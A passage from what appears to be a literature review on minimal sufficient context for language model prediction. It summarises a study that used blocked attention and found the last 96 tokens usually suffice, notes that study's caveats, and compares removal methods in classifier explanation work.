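In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They blocked attention to everything except the most recent tokens, kept the original positions, and extended the visible part until the model predicted the right token with a lead of at least 0.2 over the next most likely one. For texts of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 were enough in 75% to 80% of cases.

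These lengths are upper bounds on the smallest sufficient subset, because the visible part had to be one unbroken stretch of at least 32 tokens. The study also included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, which probably favours easy cases. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution of likely next tokens to stay close to the original, the model needed more context. Under the strictest version of this test, it needed almost all of the text in many of the shorter examples.

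None of these results shows how the size of a minimal prompt depends on the removal method. Nobody seems to have minimised the same prompts for the same generative model with two removal methods, such as deletion and blocked attention. The nearest comparison, for text classifiers, is in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Replacing removed words with random words gave larger subsets than replacing them with the mask token, but a separate network was trained for each type of replacement.
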